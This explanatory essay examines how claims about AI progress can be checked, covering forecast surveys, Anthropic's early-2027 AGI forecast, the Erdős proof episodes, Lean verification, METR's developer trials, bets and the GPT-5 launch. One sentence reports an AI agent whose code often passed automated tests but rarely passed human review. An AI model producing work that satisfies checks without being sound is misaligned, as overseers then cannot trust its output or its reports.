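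Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who, in both 2025 and 2026, used a ten-point scale for technologies to rate AI's likely importance by 2040. Superforecasters' ratings rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed. These changes are small given how quickly AI progressed in those nine months, and most people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

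### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the public mostly the same questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults answered. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do but had very different expectations of how it would develop.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
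|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also examined how people expected AI to affect employment. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market.

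Anthropic's economists also fed the answers into a model of the economy. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Even 5.4% would be about twice the growth Americans are used to, and probably few of the people surveyed had anything like it in mind. The figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not the respondents' own forecasts of growth.

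### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from how the questions are worded. Building an AI that makes one Nobel-level discovery is far easier than building an affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050. So Anthropic's 91% figure and the panel's 2050 date don't by themselves show that employees and outside experts disagree.

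Anthropic's staff and the public answered the same questions, so wording can't explain the gap between their answers. Selection probably explains part of it, since optimists are more likely to join AI companies, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has pointed out. Employees also own shares or hope to, and they influence one another. The gap looks especially wide because Anthropic's staff differ from most Americans in education and occupation as well as employer. A survey of programmers at ordinary companies would help separate these effects.

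Access to unreleased models is another possible reason. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, its employees could use a model that nearly everyone else could only read about. Someone who has watched several models improve before release may also find it easier to imagine the next one. But the two groups agreed about AI's present abilities, so secret knowledge of a much stronger system doesn't seem to be the main cause. And seeing models a few months early could justify a forecast that is decades earlier only if it revealed something about the rate of progress.

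We can't decide whose AGI forecasts to trust simply by checking who forecasts the near future best. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Lifland, who expects AGI within about a decade, and Ege Erdil, an entrepreneur who expects it to take several decades, disagree less about next year's benchmark scores than about how much AI systems with those scores will change the world.

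### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Companies seldom put a date on AGI in an official document, but in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei has described such a system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

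That autumn, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast testable. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, inferred that powerful AI would have to be able to automate AI research, most remote scientific research, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do one or more of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be wrong. Redwood gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

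To see what the forecast required, Redwood compressed the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. The schedule includes milestones that people could check along the way.

| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | What AI would be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
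| December 2026 | not comparable | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not comparable | All or nearly all AI research and development |

Redwood mainly objected that this is far faster than the trends. On METR's trend, AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success by the end of 2026, or 3-hour tasks with 80% success. Redwood considered ways progress could speed up, such as a major breakthrough or AI accelerating its own development. It argued that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen perhaps once a decade, and that AI would speed up research dramatically only after it had become much more capable.

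Estimates differ on whether AI has kept to the schedule. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in the spring of 2026 was ahead of it, while Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speed-up was well behind. I trust the lower figure more because employees can easily overestimate their own gains. The METR results are more objective. Claude Mythos Preview reached the 3-hour mark in May, more than half a year before the trend predicted, which suggests that Redwood was somewhat too pessimistic about the pace. But three hours is still very far short of many months.

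Anthropic's forecast could still come true. AI has already met one part of Amodei's description by proving unsolved mathematical theorems, though Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model leaves less time to meet the rest. It is unclear how confident the company was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but Amodei has also said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which he could have said even if he thought it unlikely. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. About half of forecasts made at that level should fail, so one failure would not show that Anthropic forecasts badly. We could already say more about the forecast's accuracy if the company had published a probability and a few milestones for 2026.

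## How individual claims are checked

Anthropic's forecast may not be settled until the middle of 2027, but people can already check the many claims about AI that concern past events. An expert can examine the evidence, or researchers can run a controlled trial. When two people disagree about the future, they can at least agree on a bet.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, was famous for posing problems, some with cash prizes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists about 1,000 of them on his website and marks each as open or solved.

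On 11 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" an Erdős problem by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, reported ten more problems that were "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, presented these literature search results as new discoveries, announcing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

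Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

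Bubeck had also posted that GPT-5 had found solutions, and about 100,000 people saw the post before he deleted it. He later explained that he had been excited about how AI helps researchers find existing work. Marcus didn't believe him, as he wrote in *Erdosgate*. Bubeck's first post supports his explanation, since it described a literature search. But it also shows that he knew the difference between finding an existing solution and producing a new one, so his later wording was careless at best.

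Bloom alone corrected the claim within a few hours. He could do this because the claim was about his own list, and anyone could open the papers and see that they were old. Yet he had missed those papers himself, although he probably knows the list better than anyone. He acknowledged that GPT-5 had done something useful. Experts can usually tell whether a proof works, but they are less reliable judges of whether it is new because they can't have read everything.

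### The unit distance proof of May 2026

Seven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one inch apart, for a given number of dots. Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. Erdős found that a carefully spaced grid does a little better when there are very many dots, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

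Erdős's grid of *n* dots has about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. The part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős thought this had to happen in any arrangement. The model found arrangements in which that part never falls below a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that this number can be 0.014, so the number of pairs per dot rises by roughly 1% each time the number of dots doubles.

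This time OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company privately contacted mathematicians, who then wrote up their conclusions without its direct involvement. Nine of them published their own shorter, more general version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine was Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October and called the original proof "completely valid". A month earlier he had put the problem on a list of his ten favourites, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy.

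The nine people named did not necessarily each check every line of the proof independently. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI had approached another of the nine, Daniel Litt, because he knew the relevant theory. But rewriting a proof tests it more rigorously than reading it, because gaps become obvious when you try to explain each step yourself.

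Gowers's account also shows how easily an expert can misunderstand a claim. When he first heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample through a long search, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He still thought the paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals.

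The mathematicians could confirm that the proof was correct, but they could not confirm all of OpenAI's other claims about it. OpenAI (2026) wrote that a general-purpose model had solved the problem "autonomously". The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they had to rely on the company's account of how the model had worked. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine, noticed that the proof used ideas very similar to published ones without crediting them. She said this would be professional malpractice for a human who knew those papers.

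Expert checking also takes time that few experts have. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of "proof indigestion", because AI now produces proofs faster than people can understand and explain them. Nine prominent mathematicians were willing to work on a famous problem, but they won't do so for every announcement.

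### What computer-checked proofs change

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant for part of this work. This is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, and the most popular is Lean. A person or, increasingly, an AI has to translate the theorem and the proof into Lean's programming language. If Lean accepts the result, readers no longer need to check the steps or trust the author. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians otherwise tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust, because nobody can verify every result they use.

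In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes how the unit distance proof was checked in Lean. Within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had translated the whole paper, but its version assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose own proof takes more than 100 pages. Lean had therefore confirmed only that Erdős was wrong if this theorem was true. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. An OpenAI model had written 1.2 million lines of code for it in three weeks, while Lean's main library, which took people nine years to build, has 2.3 million.

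Nobody has to read all 1.2 million lines to check the result. When a colleague sent Buzzard a different AI-generated counterexample in July, he refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for a Lean version. In less than five minutes, he checked that the code wouldn't damage his computer, that the theorem was stated in standard definitions, that it said what his colleague claimed, and that Lean accepted the proof. To verify Levent Alpöge's related result about unit distances with *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, people only have to audit one short file that states the theorem.

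A person still has to read that file, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem matters. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Nor does it check whether a result is new. If OpenAI had put the ten solutions of October 2025 into Lean, all of them could have passed, and Weil's claim would still have been false. Most claims about AI also can't be written as theorems. To find out whether AI makes programmers faster, for instance, we have to watch programmers work.

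### METR's trial of experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR measured whether AI made programmers faster at their own jobs. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

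Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing people who use AI with people who don't. Enthusiastic users may be better programmers, or they may save AI for easy jobs. If chance decides which tasks get AI, neither can explain a consistent difference.

| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
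| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 119 with AI, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken 80. They could generally judge time reasonably well, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing its output. Some said AI made the work feel easier, which people could readily mistake for speed.

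Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so an AI assistant could help them less, and it often missed unwritten conventions. AI might have sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. With only 16 developers, the estimate was also imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

### The gap between belief and measurement

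The programmers in METR's trial were honest, experienced and paid $150 an hour, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. A programmer's sincere testimonial is therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves. This applies to Matt Shumer's account of leaving his computer for four hours and returning to a finished app. The trial doesn't refute his account, because he was building new software, where Becker and colleagues thought large gains were possible, but we can infer little about the size of the gain from his confidence.

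People sometimes underestimate how much an AI tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which programmers completed a simple standard task 56% faster with the tool but estimated the gain at only about 35%. More often, though, people seem to overestimate the benefit. Wittig's review of studies on coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measures. This matters because most evidence about developers' productivity is self-reported, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

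The wording of a survey question can also inflate the answers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of two days, but without AI they might not have made the chart at all. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

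### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

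METR considers both figures too low, partly because AI enthusiasts were reluctant to take part, though a pay cut to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, so it saves 35% overall. If the developer keeps three of the second group out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks will show a saving of only 24%. As AI becomes more useful, people will want to hold back more tasks, which will lower the saving the trial measures.

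In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks even in the first trial, for fear of having to do them without AI. The same developer found it plausible that the early tools had slowed people down, but warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

People still cite the 19% figure, but it describes specialists using the tools of February to June 2025, before most programmers had agents that could work through a long task alone. It was a good measurement of that period, and its lesson about self-reports still holds, but readers can infer very little from it about a programmer using Astra. The second trial doesn't provide a reliable current figure, since METR calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or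 giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks are easier to control but less like real work, a problem METR originally set out to avoid.

### Bets on AI

No trial can tell us what AI will do in 2027, but two people who bet on it have to say exactly what they disagree about. A decidable bet needs a deadline, a threshold and a way to tell whether AI has reached it, all of which "AGI is coming soon" lacks.

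Gary Marcus has offered several bets to people who predict that AGI will arrive soon. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his prediction of AGI by 2029. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, with an investor's help, raised the offer to $10 million in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. An unaccepted offer doesn't settle the disagreement, and people can ignore one for many reasons besides secretly doubting their own prediction.

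Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Gary Marcus. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

Some of the tasks are easy to judge, such as turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify, or writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Others depend on taste, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Another is to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so Brundage can't win unless the judges accept at least one of the three prize-level tasks. People who agree about what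 AI has produced could still disagree about whether it is worthy of a prize.

At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding. If he puts that chance at *p*, he expects to gain 2,000 × *p* and lose 20,000 × (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 20/22. The bet favours Marcus if he thinks the chance is below 91%, so even someone who put it at 85% should have been happy to take his side. If Marcus wins, Brundage will look overconfident, but that won't prove that Marcus's general view of AI was right.

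The bet's deadline is still more than a year away. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate is nearly two years old. Since then, AI has formalized long proofs in Lean and learned unfamiliar games. This progress is relevant to two of the bet's tasks, although the judges may want more than a few impressive examples.

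Bettors can avoid needing judges by using public numbers. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) agreed on criteria based on the revenue of three companies. One criterion, which anybody can look up, was whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. But they admit that a company's revenue could also fall below its threshold because of fraud or internal turmoil, without the whole market crashing. A precise criterion makes a bet easy to settle, but it may not measure exactly what the two sides were arguing about.

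### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sceptical claims need checking too. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested "reasoning models", language models that write out a long series of steps before answering. The answers to standard mathematics tests may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

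On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

The paper spread quickly, probably in part because critics of AI seldom have a technology giant like Apple on their side. The title also overstated the results. An X user claimed in a widely shared post that Apple had proved that these models don't reason and only memorise patterns, and Marcus asked whether this was a "knockout blow" for language models. The experiments had only measured whether models could complete four kinds of puzzle.

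The best-known objections came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later explained that he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its points were serious.

One objection concerned output limits. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. If each move uses about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write. A failure at 13 disks or more is therefore not evidence about reasoning. The usual answer is that the models were already failing at eight to ten disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, so the limit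 can't explain those failures.

Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a sudden collapse in accuracy needn't mean that the models had stopped reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will solve five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, eight disks (255 moves) in 8% and ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. A person with a pencil would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. Marcus replied that we expect computers to do better than people at such tasks, which is fair, but that is a criticism of the models' reliability rather than their reasoning.

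Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, but the researchers mistakenly counted these cases as failures. Defenders of the paper answered that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, which makes the result less impressive. But a model that can run such a program can solve the puzzle, and Apple's test didn't let models run programs.

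*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported both sides. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could give their moves a few at a time, so output limits were only part of the problem. But they easily solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable cases. Puzzles that large need a bigger boat, which may make them more repetitive and in some ways easier than a puzzle with three pairs and a very small boat.

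Apple's paper still usefully shows that reasoning models in the first half of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. Apple tested the same generation of models as METR's first trial, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone citing the paper against today's systems should rerun the puzzles first.

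## Why GPT-5 lowered expectations in 2025

When Apple published its puzzle results in June 2025, OpenAI's next major model was about a year late. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5, on 7 August. It beat the company's earlier models on most tests, and its gains were about as large as the existing trend implied, but many people concluded that AI progress was slowing. People were disappointed mainly because they compared GPT-5 with what OpenAI had promised and with models released only weeks or months before.

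### What OpenAI had promised

GPT-4 impressed people in March 2023, and OpenAI expected to launch its successor in the summer of 2024, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 rollout proves product marketing still matters*. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes the delays. In December 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the project was stretching OpenAI's computing capacity. Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, and in April he postponed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini instead.

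The promises grew while people waited for GPT-5. In a January 2025 blog post, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence, TIME reported. He also predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Later that month he asked his followers to lower their expectations, but by August he was raising them again. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the space station that destroys planets in *Star Wars*. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) quotes an X user who said the anticipation felt "like christmas eve".

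Altman told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first that felt like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. Semafor reports that he also said GPT-5 was not AGI, partly because it couldn't keep learning, though he called it "a significant step along the path to AGI". People who expected GPT-5 to be AGI were expecting more than OpenAI had claimed, but a PhD-level expert in every subject was still a lot to promise.

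### The launch

OpenAI's livestream included a chart in which a lower score had a taller bar. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and explained that "people were working late and were very tired" (Tech.co, *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*).

Another problem was the router, a program that decided which of GPT-5's several models should answer each request. It malfunctioned at launch, so some users probably judged GPT-5 by answers from its weaker models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many had expected a single new model, and that some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them.

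OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown fond of it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return and admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. These complaints are poor evidence about GPT-5's abilities, since people who missed GPT-4o's personality might have been just as upset by a much more capable replacement.

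The test results were good but rarely far ahead of the competition:

| Test | GPT-5 | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 74.9% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 65.7% | 66.7% (Grok 4) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 9.9% | 16% (Grok 4) |

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 cost about half as much per task as Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Decoder, but few headlines mentioned the price. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". *New Scientist* said its modest gains suggested that AI progress was slowing down, and *The New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Field's headline, that GPT-5 had failed the hype test, was easier to defend because it required comparing the model only with its publicity, while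 the claim that progress was slowing required a comparison with earlier progress.

### GPT-5 and the existing trend

METR's time horizons allow that comparison. *The march of AI*, an *Economist* article from that August, gave a doubling time of 200-odd days. GPT-5 came out about 880 days after GPT-4, long enough for 4.4 doublings, or about 21-fold growth. The table repeats this calculation for two other pairs of models.

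| Models | Time between releases | Growth expected from the trend | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36 times | 36 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 21 times | 25 times |
| o3 to GPT-5 | under 4 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, almost exactly on the trend, though the confidence interval ran from about one hour to nearly five. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement with more long tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell to 3.5 minutes, which would make the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about sixtyfold.

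METR mainly tests well-defined software tasks that a computer can score, so these figures may exaggerate the gain in ordinary work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers that summer, describes an AI agent whose code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

The ARC-AGI results are harder to place on a trend. GPT-5 didn't beat the best existing scores, but Grok 4 had set those only about a month earlier, which is too short a gap to show a plateau. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found that the model's improvement on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was in line with the trend.

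### Why the improvement looked small

Someone who switched to GPT-5 in August 2025 after using only the original GPT-4 would have gained 29 months of progress at once, while someone who had been using o3 gained less than four months. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier version of GPT had been a massive jump but "four to five was not noticeably better". By then he had probably seen many models that were better than GPT-4, and it is hard to keep using a two-year-old chatbot as the standard of comparison.

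Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that GPT-4 couldn't search the internet or run code when it launched. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50, compared with $3.44 for GPT-5. On a demanding set of real programming problems, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

GPT-4 had also benefited from lucky timing. The first ChatGPT used technology that was nearly a year old, so users who moved to GPT-4 a few months later received well over a year's progress in one step. After that, competition made companies release models almost as soon as they had trained them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, with large gains in mathematics, programming and science, and released a stronger version, o3-pro, less than two months before GPT-5. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have given o3 the name GPT-5 and probably satisfied more people with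 the same technology.

Old tests also made the improvement look smaller. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the *New Scientist* article, still gave MMLU as one of his two examples when Obsolete asked which tests he had in mind.

### Talk of a plateau

An article on the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* page suggested that the router might be an admission that language models could not improve much further. It could equally have been a way to save money on easy questions. Said Kaymakci, a career coach and consultant, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) that he had believed Altman's story about AGI until the launch. He reasonably complained that OpenAI had disrupted people's work. He also took the return of the old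 models as a sign of a technical plateau, but it mostly showed that customers wanted them back.

The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall" and quoted Miles Brundage as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. Brundage complained that it had left out the rest of his statement, in which he said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper then updated the article.

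The disappointment also reached Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete links this mood to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had already announced in July that the government would grant the licences, so GPT-5 can hardly have been the original reason.

Some forecasters had better grounds for moving their dates later. They had expected time horizons to double about every four months, which would have put GPT-5 at about three hours. Its actual result fit the slower, long-term trend, which was mild evidence against their forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to the end of 2029 by that August, though other evidence may have contributed. In a LessWrong thread started by tdko, after another company's model scored below GPT-5, one commenter concluded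 that the "faster exponential" had not held up. Another objected that this compared different companies' models. Both had a point, and METR's confidence intervals were too wide for a single result to settle the question.

### The MIT report and the fall in technology shares

Technology shares fell in the third week of August. Fortune (2025) reported two supposed reasons: Altman had said there was an AI bubble, and an MIT report had apparently found that 95% of companies' AI pilots failed. Both were weak reasons to sell, and Altman had been talking about start-ups whose shares aren't traded on the stock market.

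Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. They wrote on behalf of NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Their summary says that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI, but their results are less dramatic:

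| Share of organisations that had | Custom or task-specific AI tools | General chatbots such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Run a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |

The 95% figure covers only task-specific tools and includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted one. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted general chatbots.

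These percentages probably represent very few organisations. If they came from the 52 organisations interviewed, 20% is about ten and 5% is two or three. One more success would have raised the 5% to between 6% and 8%. Goedecke wonders whether all 52 interviews produced specific data.

Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everybody ten minutes a day might not qualify, even though that isn't "zero return". In their appendix, they define success differently, as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and say they measured the financial return six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that this may have been too soon and that organisations used different definitions of success.

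They also had something to promote. They blame the failures largely on tools that don't learn from their users, and recommend agents that do, along with NANDA's own technology for connecting agents. That is a reason to ask for the data. According to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, said NANDA should release the data or retract the report.

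The figure changed as it spread. Estrada's article *MIT report* (2025) appeared on 18 August under a headline stating that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The article also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, far more than the report lists. The report itself refers to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", so journalists weren't solely responsible for the headline. Some investors then treated the number as a judgement on AI as a whole, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in share prices it caused.

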